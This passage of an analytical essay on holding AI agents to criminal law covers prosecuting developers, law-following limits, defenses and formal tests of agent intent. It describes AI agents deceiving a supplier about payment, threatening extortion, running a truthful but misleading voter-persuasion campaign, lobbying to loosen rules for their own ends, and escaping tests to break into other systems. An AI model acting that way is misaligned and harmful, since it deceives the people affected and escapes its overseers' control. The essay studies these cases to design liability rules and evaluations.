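Most proposals for closing the gap would reduce what prosecutors have to prove. Peterson and Nolette suggest that legislators could make negligence or gross negligence sufficient for some crimes, and could extend a rule from food and drug law under which corporate officers can be guilty of a misdemeanor without a guilty state of mind. In the meantime, Peterson and Nolette expect prosecutors to rely more on civil statutes. Krook would make developers strictly liable for society-wide harms, and users and hired people strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. These proposals have the advantages and drawbacks of objective standards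 for agents, but with the important difference that the defendants are people who can go to prison.

Mukherjee and Chang would instead treat an agent's observable features as evidence about the humans behind it. Its goal-directedness would stand in for intent, its predictive processing for foresight, and its safety architecture for the standard of care. A diagram of causes would then connect what the agent did to the choices of its developers, the companies that adapted or deployed it, and its users. In their leading example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent builds a team of smaller agents that copy vast amounts of protected material. A court could not blame the user for that request or the smaller agents for the copying, so it would have to look at how people designed and deployed the system.

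An investigator who used this method on the supplier case might find that the developer had rewarded the agent for meeting deadlines and never checked its statements about payment against the bank's records. That would be good evidence of carelessness, but it would not show the intent to deceive that theft by false pretense requires. The method seems most useful where carelessness is enough for liability. Mukherjee and Chang's case studies, which include a car collision and a biased hiring algorithm, come from tort, civil rights, constitutional and antitrust law.

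### The debate over prosecuting AI companies

The gap became real in 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems. *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* (2026), an opinion piece in Common Dreams, asked whether executives would adopt stronger safety measures if they faced prosecution whenever a system they had created broke the law, a standard that, taken literally, would mean strict liability.

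Officials were more cautious. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, reported that FBI director Kash Patel told Congress the bureau should pursue people who create models to commit crimes, but he did not want to punish those who make something lawful that a criminal later alters. A company whose own model breaks out of a test fits neither description, so this policy would probably not cover the 2026 cases. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who violated criminal law.

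Michael Zweiback, a former Justice Department lawyer who used to run a cybercrime section in Los Angeles, said that the department had statutes it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly. If an agent escaped and did substantial damage, prosecutors would have to decide whether to make an example of the company. Kiran Raj, also a former Justice Department lawyer, was more doubtful. The main hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, repeatedly uses the words "knowingly" and "intentionally", and there was no sign that any of the companies had told an agent to enter another network. Raj accepted that an agent might be acting intentionally but thought it would be "pretty hard to attribute" that intent to the company.

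Raj seems to have the stronger argument about that statute. It punishes reckless damage only when the offender intentionally gained access without permission, so a prosecutor would still have to find a person who meant to break in.

Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the situation to owning a tiger and not locking its cage, though he hesitated to call the models tigers. Krook makes a similar comparison with a British statute on dangerous animals, under which a keeper can be liable without fault. Marjorie Knoller's case suggests that an owner becomes a criminal when the harm comes after warnings. The disclosures of 2026 are such warnings, so the next company that runs a similar test without making sure the model is cut off from the internet will find it harder to call the result unexpected.

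### What people would have to prevent

A manager who may be guilty of letting an agent misbehave needs to know what counts as misbehavior. The instrument view therefore requires a behavioral specification as much as competing views do, although its specification describes what humans must prevent rather than what the agent can be guilty of. California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois already impose duties on developers in this way.

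Criminal statutes are a poor source of duties for the people who make and use robots. In *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law*, Hörnle argues that general prohibitions on killing, injuring or damaging property are too broad to guide them. Hörnle prefers specific rules for producing, programming and using robots, and thinks that industry standards might keep up with the technology better than legislation.

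For the purchasing agent, such a specification might have two parts. The first would forbid the agent from telling a supplier it has paid unless the bank's records confirm it. The second would require the company to compare the agent's messages with those records every day, and to suspend the agent if it finds a false one. An evaluator could score the first part without asking about anyone's state of mind. If the case came to court, the mental element would depend on what the managers had learned from the daily checks and what they did next.

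Test results would then become evidence against the people behind the agent. A developer that saw its agent lie in twenty test messages and released it anyway could hardly claim not to have expected more lies. This gives developers a reason to avoid testing, but a limited one, since deliberate ignorance can count as knowledge.

The two-part specification works for false statements about payment because bank records show whether they are true. It works less well for the agent that warns a late supplier that it may tell customers about the delay, since the same words could be a courtesy or extortion. Britain already requires companies to prevent fraud committed on their behalf, and a legislature could similarly require them to prevent extortion by agents. Managers would then need to know why the agent wrote each message so that they could stop the extortionate ones and let the courteous ones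 through.

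## The view that criminal law is the wrong rulebook

Some critics think the content of criminal law is wrong for agents. Legislators wrote it for human beings, who work slowly, get tired and can only be in one place at a time. Even if evaluators could tell exactly what an agent knew and intended, and so which of its actions would have been crimes for a person, a developer might want to prevent different actions.

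### Lawful harm

*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) argues that an agent could obey every existing law and still do great harm. Kolt, who also led the survey that proposed having agents follow laws "as if" they were human, considers what would happen to the legal system if agents outperformed people at most economically valuable work. Current laws were not designed for actors with superhuman speed, numbers and skill. For example, billions of agents might rapidly make small decisions that are individually harmless but collectively destructive.

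A mild version could happen with purchasing agents. Suppose a small supplier has a thousand customers, each with thirty days to pay, and most used to pay within a week because their clerks paid invoices as they arrived. If every customer's agent now waits until the last permitted hour, the supplier may be unable to pay its own staff, even though no agent has lied, threatened anyone or broken a contract.

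Kolt also quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagined giving an AI system the world's financial information, all its laws and the goal of "maximum profit legally." Schneier expected the system to find new ways around the rules, including some that people would never notice.

Political persuasion may be the clearest case of harm that criminal law does not prohibit. Suppose a mining company wants voters to reject a ballot measure on groundwater. It has an agent write individually to each of the state's two million voters, with instructions never to state a falsehood. The agent truthfully tells a retired couple that the measure would raise water bills, but not that the increase would be a dollar a month. It tells a farmer about the extra paperwork, and a young father about a playground that the measure would delay. It never mentions the contaminated wells that led to the measure.

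None of this is theft by false pretense, because the agent makes no false statement and takes no property. Silence counts as a pretense only where there is a duty to speak, and campaigners normally have no such duty to voters. It isn't extortion either, because the agent threatens nobody. Even perfect evidence that the agent meant to leave voters with a false picture would not change the result, because it never performs the act that either crime requires.

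A human campaigner could lawfully say the same things on a doorstep, but at fifty conversations a day would reach only 1,500 voters in a month. The company would need more than 1,300 campaigners to reach everyone, and some of them would discuss what they were doing with each other, object or talk to a journalist. The agent can reach everyone without them. If everyone votes and it persuades one voter in fifty to switch sides, the margin moves by 80,000 votes.

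Kolt considers the reply that none of this is new, since companies and governments also have superhuman capabilities and the law has dealt with them for centuries. Kolt calls the law's record "mixed". The comparison suggests that the critics are right about criminal law but too pessimistic about law in general. Legislators dealt with monopolies by writing competition law rather than stretching the definition of theft, and an agent that followed competition law would not fix prices.

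New laws take time, however, and agents may help write them. Kolt warns that an agent with influence over cryptocurrency rules could loosen them to remove obstacles to its own transactions.

### Laws that nobody expects to enforce in full

Criminal law also forbids many things that people do every day. Prosecutors may decline to charge someone even when the evidence is strong, perhaps because the harm was trivial or other cases matter more. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that this prosecutorial discretion is unavoidable because no agency can investigate every technical violation.

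O'Keefe and colleagues cite the legal philosopher Kent Greenawalt, who observed that officials adopt some rules without expecting anyone to enforce them in full, because simple rules are easier to draft and administer. Hartzog's *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* therefore treats inefficiency as a safeguard against perfect enforcement of laws that legislators wrote assuming some leniency.

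Some laws depend more on lenient enforcement than others. *Freeing the Law with LOCUS* (2026), which presents a collection of American local ordinances, measures how much a person's exposure to enforcement depends on officials' choices rather than the person's conduct. This dependence is high when a law is so vague or broad that many people violate it and officials can choose whom to pursue. A ban on loitering would probably score high. An agent that applied the ban literally might refuse to let a delivery driver wait outside a locked warehouse, even though police would ignore it.

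For about twenty years, legal scholars have debated what would happen under "perfect enforcement", in which technology detects or prevents every violation. *Perfect Enforcement Of Law* (Mulligan, 2008) gives early examples, such as cameras that photograph cars running red lights. *The right to break the law?* (Custers, 2023) distinguishes surveillance, which detects violations, from "technoregulation", which builds a rule into the environment, as a speed bump does. A law-following agent is more like technoregulation.

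Custers compares the law to a species that evolves through small variations in its DNA. If nobody can break a rule, people may never find out that it has become unfair. *The Value of Breaking the Law* gives the example of Minnesota, where sodomy laws effectively made homosexuality a crime until 2001 and same-sex marriage became legal in 2013. If the police had caught every offender from the start, the change would probably never have happened.

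People also seem to dislike perfect enforcement when little is at stake. *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) studied the cameras and software that Major League Baseball developed over seven years to judge whether a pitch passes through the strike zone. In a 2024 survey by the league, only 8% of players and coaches and 23% of fans wanted the system to make every call. The most popular option was to have human umpires make the calls and let teams challenge them. The rulebook defines the strike zone precisely, so vagueness alone can't explain the preference for human judgment.

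Most of these arguments are about human freedom, so they apply less directly to agents. A purchasing agent that refuses to let a van double-park isn't giving up a chance to protest, and its principal can still drive the van. But the arguments become stronger as people do more through agents. If nearly everyone traveled, shopped and published through agents that obeyed every law, an unjust law would take effect without police enforcement. A post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Stanford CIS (2010), gives the example of Rosa Parks, who could never have reached the front of the bus if the bus itself had enforced segregation.

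The workshop report on law-following AI by O'Keefe and colleagues gives a more ordinary example. If regulators moved from selective to comprehensive automated monitoring of compliance with Europe's data protection law, rules they now rarely enforce would have effects legislators never intended.

### How much legal risk an agent may run

An agent that avoided every action with any chance of being illegal would do almost nothing. O'Keefe recognized this in 2022 in a series of online posts presenting an early version of the proposal. He suggested weighting legal risks heavily in the agent's decisions to keep those risks at an acceptable level. A commenter preferred a cutoff, so that an agent would not consider an action with, say, a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone, just as a chess program does not consider illegal moves.

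With weights, a large enough profit can outweigh any fixed penalty. An agent that counts a fraud as a $1 million cost will refuse to cheat a supplier out of $40,000 but may commit a fraud worth $5 million. A cutoff avoids this but is too rigid for minor rules, where a small risk of a parking fine may be worth taking.

Whichever method a developer chooses, a risk that is tolerable for a person may be far too high for an agent. Suppose a manager sends fifty legally doubtful emails a year, each with a 1% chance of breaking the law. On average, the manager commits one violation every two years. An agent that sends 100,000 such emails a year at the same risk commits an average of 1,000 violations a year. To keep that average to one, its average risk per email would have to be one in 100,000.

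The developer should therefore limit the total number of expected violations as well as the risk of each action, with a much lower limit for serious offenses. The agent's response to uncertainty should also depend on whether it is unsure about the facts or the law. An agent that is unsure whether a payment went through can check the bank's records. If it is unsure whether a threat to publicize a delay is extortion, more facts may not help, and it should ask a lawyer or leave the threat out.

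### When laws conflict or are unjust

Kolt and colleagues suggest that an agent acting in several places at once could work out whose criminal law applies by using location data, legal agreements that name the applicable law, and a regularly updated database of each jurisdiction's rules. Agreements are of limited use for criminal law, though, because two companies can choose English law to govern their contract but can't legalize fraud by agreement.

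Many apparent conflicts between jurisdictions' laws are only differences in strictness. Some American states let a person record a phone call if one participant consents, while others require everyone's consent. An agent can obey both rules by getting everyone's consent.

Compliance is harder when one country requires what another forbids. The United States bans most trade with Cuba, while Canada forbids companies on its territory to comply with parts of that ban. An agent that buys for the Canadian subsidiary of an American company could break American law by ordering Cuban goods and Canadian law by refusing to order them because of the ban. The agent should not decide by itself which law to break. The safest course is usually to pause, explain the conflict to its principal and let lawyers resolve it, since the company may be able to get a license or an exemption.

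Requiring agents to follow the strictest law everywhere would be simple but dangerous. If one country makes it a crime to insult the president, an agent with a single user there might stop criticizing that president to anyone. Developers can reduce this problem by applying only the laws of places closely connected to the action.

Even when a law clearly applies, perhaps an agent should not follow it. Kolt and colleagues think that a robustly aligned system must not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They are less sure about cases such as a tax law that harms a minority too weak to change it through elections. If agents chose which laws to obey, the law would no longer apply equally to everyone. One answer they consider is to align agents with international human rights, even where a country's own law violates those rights.

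It also matters whether an unjust law forbids something or commands it. An agent that obeys an unjust ban on a newspaper fails people it should help, but an agent that obeys an order to report the newspaper's readers helps to persecute them. The laws against murder, theft and extortion are all prohibitions, so an agent that obeys only those laws never has to persecute anyone out of respect for the law. It still needs some other reason to refuse if its principal orders it to persecute someone.

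Local custom can be as bad a guide as an unjust statute. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations and not their flaws, considers places where bribes and nepotism are normal. An agent that adapted to local preferences there would be under pressure to help with both. The paper proposes that AI systems should never fabricate evidence, facilitate bribes or help users evade legitimate courts. Someone who thinks some statutes are unjust can still accept this proposal, because it assumes only that people need predictable rules to cooperate.

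### Necessity, duress and defense of others

A person with a valid defense is not guilty, so the crime-if-human test seems to include defenses. But the test only describes what an agent did. A developer must also decide whether to train the agent to act on a defense, and either choice has risks. Some defenses may not suit agents at all. Self-defense, for example, is hard to apply to an agent with no right to protect itself.

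Necessity is the most tempting defense. Suppose the purchasing agent works for a hospital, its payment has failed, and a patient will die unless a ventilator part arrives tonight. The agent should first tell the supplier the truth and ask for credit. If the supplier refuses, a human buyer who then lied to get the part might have a choice-of-evils defense. An agent that can never use this defense may let the patient die to obey a rule that a court would not have enforced against a person.

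If an agent can use the necessity defense, people will learn to invent emergencies. Suppose users claim an emergency 10,000 times, ten of the claims are true, and the agent judges 95% of both true and false claims correctly. It will accept nine or ten true claims and about 500 false ones, so about 98% of the crimes it commits in response will be unjustified. Courts can judge a person's claim of necessity afterwards, with evidence from both sides, but the agent has to decide on the spot. A story that fools one copy of the agent will probably also fool the others.

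Duress excuses people because the law does not expect them to withstand every threat. A developer can and should train an agent to withstand threats against itself. Otherwise, anyone could make it steal by threatening to delete it. Threats against people are different. If a robber holds a gun to a clerk's head and orders the bank's agent to transfer $10,000, the law would excuse a human employee who obeyed, and the bank would probably want the agent to obey too. But if the agent always obeyed, criminals would falsely claim to have hostages.

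Defense of others allows a person to use reasonable force against someone who is unlawfully attacking a third person. Most agents have no body, so the nearest equivalent might be breaking into the computer of a man who seems to be planning to attack his wife. An agent that sees only a few of his files could mistake a crime novel for a plan. It can usually alert a person instead of breaking in, but an autonomous weapon may not have time to do so. O'Keefe and colleagues warn in their workshop report that a weapon that wrongly refused to fire at a lawful target could endanger the soldiers relying on it.

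Developers and principals could avoid most of these dilemmas by setting exceptions in advance, as traffic laws do for ambulances that need to exceed the speed limit. The hospital could give its agent an emergency line of credit, and the bank could authorize small transfers whenever a clerk presses an alarm. In other cases the agent would refuse to commit the crime and contact a person. This would sometimes turn out worse than what a wise human would have done, but it would make false emergencies and threats much less useful to criminals. Evaluators could still record that a person would have had a defense, so that developers do not treat a misguided rescue like a theft.

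### Choosing a core set of offenses

Much of the case against criminal law assumes that an agent would have to follow all of it and nothing else. O'Keefe and colleagues propose neither requirement, and they expect that agents will also need some new laws specific to them. Even critics of perfect enforcement may want to make an exception for the worst crimes. The Stanford CIS post discusses the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's question of whether people who could make murder impossible would really decline to do so.

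A core set could consist of offenses that cause serious harm, that almost every country prohibits, that officials do not routinely ignore, and that an agent can avoid while doing its job. The table applies these conditions to some candidates.

| Rule | In the core? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Murder, assault, theft and extortion | Yes | Almost every country prohibits them, and honest work rarely requires anything similar |
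| Bribery and fabricating evidence | Yes | They are serious crimes even where officials tolerate them, and they weaken the enforcement of other laws |
| Technical breaches of data protection rules | No, but the agent should weigh the risk | Enforcement is selective, and the rules differ between countries |
| Loitering and double-parking | No, but the agent should weigh the risk | The harm is small, and officials expect some violations |
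| Insulting a head of state | No | Many countries protect such speech |

The first row is the list in the California, New York and Illinois statutes. Bribery fails the test of consistent enforcement in some countries, so anyone who includes it has to give more weight to the harm than to local practice. A developer who makes that choice alone loses some of the democratic legitimacy that was a reason for using the law. Legislators could choose the core set instead.

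O'Keefe's 2022 posts led to an argument over whether such a set of laws would add anything. A commenter reasoned that an agent that follows human preferences will already obey any law that is obviously good in all circumstances, and that if the agent already cares about human well-being, extra laws can only make it worse. The commenter accepted that laws might be better than nothing for an agent whose goals had no connection to human well-being, but worried that an agent might persuade people to legalize whatever it wanted to do.

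O'Keefe replied that an agent can follow its principal's preferences without following anyone else's. The manager who wants parts by Friday may be happy for the supplier to lose $40,000. A law against fraud adds protection for the supplier, whose preferences the agent isn't serving.

The commenter is probably right about an agent that reliably understood and served everyone's interests, but nobody knows how to build one or check that it has those qualities. Prohibiting a core set of offenses would barely restrict such an agent, since it would rarely have reason to steal or extort. The danger that an agent will lobby to change the law is harder to dismiss, especially if it can persuade two million voters without saying anything false.

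Preventing that kind of persuasion requires other norms. A rule against creating false impressions, even with true statements, would cover the groundwater campaign. Company documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution can contain rules that go beyond the law. Workshop participants discussed fiduciary duties, the duties of loyalty and care that a lawyer owes a client, and overwhelmingly agreed that chatbots meet the traditional conditions for them. But a duty to the user would not protect voters from a mining company's agent, because the company is the user. Some participants considered extending the duty to the general public, which would protect voters but leave the agent to balance many conflicting interests.

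Limiting the rulebook to a core set of offenses makes it much shorter, but that set includes theft by false pretense and extortion, so evaluators still need evidence of what the agent was trying to do.

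## Whether an agent's intent can be defined and tested

An evaluator can rerun an agent in a slightly different situation and see whether it still lies, whereas a jury has to infer what a human buyer was trying to do from a single course of events. To use this advantage, the evaluator needs a definition of intent that specifies what to change and how to interpret the result.

### Realists and interpretivists

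The workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues describes two approaches to mental states. Realists try to establish the state that the subject actually has and experiences. Interpretivists ascribe whichever state best explains and predicts the subject's behavior. Many interpretivists draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires and expecting it to act rationally on them. People take this stance when they play chess against a computer and guess that it wants to trap their queen.

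Suppose a purchasing agent tells suppliers the truth except when a deadline is close, when it falsely says it has paid. An interpretivist could conclude that the agent intends to get goods by deception, because this explanation predicts which messages will be false much better than the explanation that its payment screen is faulty. A realist would also want to know whether anything inside the agent corresponds to that intention.

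The workshop's organizers asked participants which approach they preferred. Participants were evenly split for humans, but most favored some form of interpretivism for AI systems, although many doubted that such systems have mental states. The participants had chosen to attend a workshop on law-following AI, so the poll is weak evidence of what lawyers or philosophers in general think.

Looking for a functional mental state inside the agent is a broadly realist approach, but it does not require deciding whether machines are conscious. The formal definitions below work with either approach because they can describe the agent's own calculations or just the pattern in its behavior.

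### Intent as the reason for an action

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome.

To turn this into a calculation, they describe what the agent believes and wants with three components:

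- K is the set of situations the agent considers possible, including what causes what in each.
- Pr is the probability the agent gives to each situation.
- u is a utility function, a number for how good the agent finds each complete outcome.

The expected utility of an action a, written EU(a), is the average utility of its outcomes across situations, weighted by the probability of each situation. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

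An agent intends an *action* if it performs the action, has at least one alternative, and expects no alternative to be better. A person having an epileptic seizure therefore does not intend to move. Whether someone with a gun to their head intends to hand over the money depends on whether refusing counts as an option.

Intending to affect an *outcome* takes more. Let O be the outcome variables in question, such as what the supplier believes. There must be a set O′ that includes O, and an alternative action a′, for which

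EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with O′ fixed as under a)

The right-hand side is the expected utility of doing a′ instead, if the variables in O′ still took the values that a would have given them. When the inequality holds, the agent has no reason to prefer a to a′ if those values are guaranteed either way. O′ must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller set would satisfy the inequality, which excludes irrelevant side effects. The alternatives come from a reference set, REF(a), chosen by whoever applies the definition.

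The larger set O′ handles agents who have several reasons for acting. Suppose, for example, that Louis plants a bomb where two people are having lunch because he wants both dead. If either were going to die anyway, he would still plant it to kill the other. Considering each death separately would absurdly imply that he intended neither, while considering them together shows that he intended both.

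### What the lie to the supplier was for

Suppose the purchasing agent assigns a utility of 10 to delivery of the parts and -1 to lying, perhaps because its developer trained it to avoid false statements. It expects the supplier to ship with probability 0.9 after the lie and 0.1 after an honest message.

| Situation | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| The agent lies | 0.9 × 10 − 1 | 8 |
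| The agent is honest | 0.1 × 10 | 1 |
| The agent is honest, but the supplier believes it has been paid anyway | 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
| The agent is honest, but the supplier runs short of cash anyway | 0.1 × 10 | 1 |

The agent lies because lying is worth 8 and honesty is worth 1. The third row is a hypothetical case in which the supplier's bank has wrongly reported the payment as received and the supplier trusts its bank over the agent. Honesty is then worth 9, so the agent would have no reason to lie. The agent therefore lied in order to create the false belief, which means it intended that belief. The same calculation shows that it intended the delivery.

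The agent did not, however, intend the supplier's cash shortage. A supplier that ships without payment may be unable to pay its own staff, but the agent gains nothing from this. If the shortage were going to happen anyway, honesty would still be worth only 1, and the agent would still lie.

These conclusions don't depend much on the exact numbers. With a penalty of 1 for lying, they hold for any value of delivery above 1.25, and below that the agent would not lie, so an evaluator does not have to measure how much value the agent assigns to delivery.

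The choice of reference set matters more. Suppose the agent could also have threatened the supplier, which would have worked equally well but carried a utility penalty of 2, for an expected utility of 7. If the threat is the only alternative in the reference set, fixing the delivery leaves the threat at 7, still worse than the lie. By this comparison, the agent intended only to avoid the threat's larger penalty, not to get the parts.

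Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the reference set can change the answer, and suggest that it may need to include what society regards as the moral choice. In their example, someone saves one person instead of two because saving two would ruin a pair of new shoes. The rescuer intended only to save that person when the alternative is doing nothing, but also intended to protect the shoes when the alternative is saving two. A sensible rule for the crime-if-human test would be to always include a lawful alternative, such as telling the supplier the truth.

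### Intending a particular outcome

So far the definition identifies which variables an agent meant to affect, but not what values it wanted them to have. A surgeon who operates on a dying patient means to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that an intended outcome must be the best one the action could produce.

This is too demanding. If there were a small chance that the supplier would ship twice the order by mistake, and the agent would prefer that, the agent would have intended only the double shipment, and the ordinary order would count as unintended when it arrived.

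Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, fix this problem by asking about outcomes in particular circumstances. They use a causal influence model, a diagram of causes and effects in which some variables are chance events, one is the agent's decision, and others are the agent's utility. A setting, e, is one complete way in which the background chances could turn out. A policy, π, is the agent's rule for choosing what to do given what it observes. An agent following π intentionally causes the outcomes of the variables O in setting e if it meets three conditions:

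1. There is a set of variables Y that includes O, and each variable in Y has its own set of settings. W stands for all these sets of settings together. The setting e must be in the set for every variable in O.
2. The reference set contains another policy, π′, for which E(π) ≤ E(π′; Y, W). Here E(π) is the expected total utility of following π. E(π′; Y, W) is the expected total utility of following π′ if each variable in Y keeps the value it would have had under π, but only in the settings that W lists for it.
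3. No smaller choice of variables or settings satisfies the second condition.

In the supplier case, suppose 10% of suppliers would ship regardless, 80% would ship only if they believed they had been paid, and 10% would not ship. If the 80% were guaranteed to hold the false belief whatever the agent told them, honesty would be worth (0.1 + 0.8) × 10 = 9. The agent therefore intentionally causes the false belief in those suppliers, but not in the ones that would have shipped anyway.

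This matches the rule that theft is complete only if the supplier relied on the lie. But it fits attempted theft poorly, since an agent that lies to a supplier who would have shipped anyway has still tried to deceive the supplier. To score attempts, an evaluator should check whether the agent intended the supplier to hold the false belief in any of the settings the agent thought possible, not just in the one that occurred.

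Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if its decision was an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. In their example, a man driving to his uncle's house to kill him loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The man wanted his uncle dead and caused the death, but he did not intend to cause it by running over the pedestrian.

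### Side effects that are virtually certain

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) starts from criminal law and sets out twelve requirements for a definition of intent. The agent must have had a choice, and must have acted instead of only planning to. It must have foreseen the result as possible, but not necessarily as likely, because an assassin who takes a very long shot still intends to kill. The agent also intended any result that was a necessary means to something else it intended.

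Intent also depends on what the agent believed when it acted, not on whether it succeeded. A man who plants a fake bomb that the police sold him as real still intends an explosion. Likewise, an agent that lies to get parts still intends to deceive even if, unknown to the agent, the supplier has already shipped them.

Another of the requirements is that a definition should cover oblique intent. The definitions by Ward and colleagues and by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner don't, because they cover only what an agent aims at. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, adds the missing part. Suppose an agent does a, intending an outcome y. It obliquely intends a separate side effect x if at least one of these is true:

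(a) P(x | a) > C

(b) P(x | a, y) > C

P(x | a) is the agent's own estimate of the probability that x happens if it does a. P(x | a, y) is the same estimate, counting only the cases in which the agent also gets y. C is a threshold between 0 and 1, and would have to be high, since English judges tell juries to look for a "virtual certainty".

The second condition covers methods that are unlikely to work. In Ashton's example, a plane's owner plants a bomb on it to collect the insurance, but the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of going off. The passengers will probably survive, so the first condition is not met. But if the owner's plan works, the passengers are certain to die, so the owner obliquely intends their deaths.

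Suppose that 99% of suppliers who ship without payment run short of cash, and that the threshold C is 0.95. The probability of a shortage after the lie is 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.89, which is below the threshold. Given that the supplier ships, the probability is 0.99, which exceeds C. The agent therefore obliquely intended the shortage, although it did not aim at it.

The shortage is not an element of theft by false pretense, so it does not affect whether the agent's conduct was theft. Oblique intent matters more when the false belief itself is a side effect. Suppose the agent enters "paid" in an internal form to clear its task list, knowing that the software copies every entry to the supplier. It gains nothing from the supplier's belief, so it does not directly intend to deceive, but the supplier is virtually certain to be misled. Ashton cites a scholar who argues that such certainty is enough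 for deceit in English civil law. A behavioral specification should state whether it is enough for the agent.

The specification should also apply the threshold to each message separately. Otherwise, an honest agent relying on a confirmation screen that fails one time in 200 would count as obliquely intending to mislead someone, because at least one of every 1,000 such messages is almost certain to be false.

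Ashton's definition of *direct* intent is less successful. Under it, an agent aims at a result if it could foresee the result and had an alternative less likely to cause it. Ashton thinks courts reason this way about someone who points a loaded gun at a person's head and fires. Read literally, though, the definition would make nearly every foreseeable side effect a direct aim, including the deaths on the plane, which Ashton treats as obliquely intended. It would also classify the agent that trusted the confirmation screen as directly intending to mislead, because sending no message would have been less likely to mislead. The definition by Ward and colleagues is better for direct intent.

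### Rerunning the agent with the outcome guaranteed

All these calculations of direct intent use the agent's utility function, which an evaluator rarely knows. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a version that relies only on behavior. The evaluator compares the agent's policy in its original environment with its policy in a second environment, where the outcome in question is guaranteed. If the policies differ, the agent intended the outcome, again provided that no smaller set of variables or settings would have changed its behavior. For the purchasing agent, the evaluator would make the supplier believe from the start that it had been paid, and see whether the agent still lied.

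Ward and colleagues prove that this test gives the same answers as the version with utilities, assuming that the agent always finds the best policy, however the environment changes, and that it departs from the alternative policy only when it gains by doing so.

The second assumption is a problem with agents that have no aversion to lying. If lying carried no penalty for the purchasing agent, lying and honesty would both be worth 9 once the supplier's belief was guaranteed. The agent might keep lying simply because it was indifferent between the two, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that it had never intended to deceive. The test is therefore most likely to clear the agents with the least aversion to dishonesty.

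Ward and colleagues first applied the test to other researchers' results from CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. One agent had trained only on levels where the coin was at the far right. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it ignored the coin and kept running to the right, so it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course, so it had intended to get the coin.

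The test has also been tried on GPT-4. In one conversation, a user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew an aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This suggests that the first answer was meant to get the user to seek help. In another conversation, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting when the user said "banana" but continued when the user said "apple".

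In the last example, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, into English, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Applied mechanically, the test wrongly implies that GPT-4 translated the instructions in order to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two better explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, much as the driver did not recognize his uncle. Or the mention of C-4 may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

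The same thing could easily happen with the purchasing agent. Telling the agent that the supplier wrongly believes it has been paid ensures that the agent believes this, but also draws its attention to the falsehood. If the agent then becomes honest, it may be because it no longer needs to lie or because the wording reminded it not to. An evaluator would need matched variants of the scenario to separate these explanations.

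These early results come mostly from single exchanges with a model that is now several generations old. Later work has developed this approach. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis, proposes calculating an "intention quotient" from a record of what an agent did. If the evidence is inconclusive, the method generates and analyzes similar scenarios until it reaches a conclusion or a preset limit. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines controlled changes to an agent's environment with measurements of its internal states. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts the definition by Ward and colleagues but uses it to assess whether a system was designed a certain way in order to produce an outcome. This provides useful evidence about developers but will miss an agent that lies without having been designed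 to.

### Agents without stable preferences

The definitions of direct intent assume an agent with consistent preferences, and researchers disagree about whether language models have them. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models choose between tasks and then perform the ones they chose. They found stable preferences, which were stronger and more coherent in more capable models. The models also tended to avoid questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome, which is worrying in an agent that has to tell suppliers about failed payments. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models rarely made contradictory economic choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

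By contrast, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) found in *Incoherent Values?* that even the most capable models they tested were significantly incoherent. Greater capability did not seem to help, although time to reason did. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's preferences between countries changed with its deployment context. The results may differ partly because the experiments asked models about different things. Choosing between two spreadsheet tasks is closer to a purchasing agent's work than comparing the value of lives in two countries.

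In the supplier case, the agent's preferences don't have to be globally consistent. The agent could value delivery at 5 on Monday and 50 on Friday, and the false belief would be the purpose of its lie on both days. It could also have incoherent opinions about countries. Its preferences only need to stay the same between the original run and the rerun in which the false belief is guaranteed, but the C-4 example shows that a few added words can change them.

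Evaluators also can't replace the rerun with a questionnaire. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) cites earlier findings that models often endorse one position and act on another, and argues that researchers should test the link between measured preferences and behavior instead of assuming it. For example, an agent that ranks honesty above punctuality in a survey may still lie to meet a deadline.

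*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) makes the more fundamental objection that nobody can objectively measure whether a system is directed toward a goal, because the answer depends on how the observer describes the goal and the environment. A mouse running toward cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Examining the mouse's internal states would not settle this, because the observer would still have to decide which states counted as wanting cheese. If two mice react to each other, the calculations needed to measure goal-directedness quickly become unmanageable.

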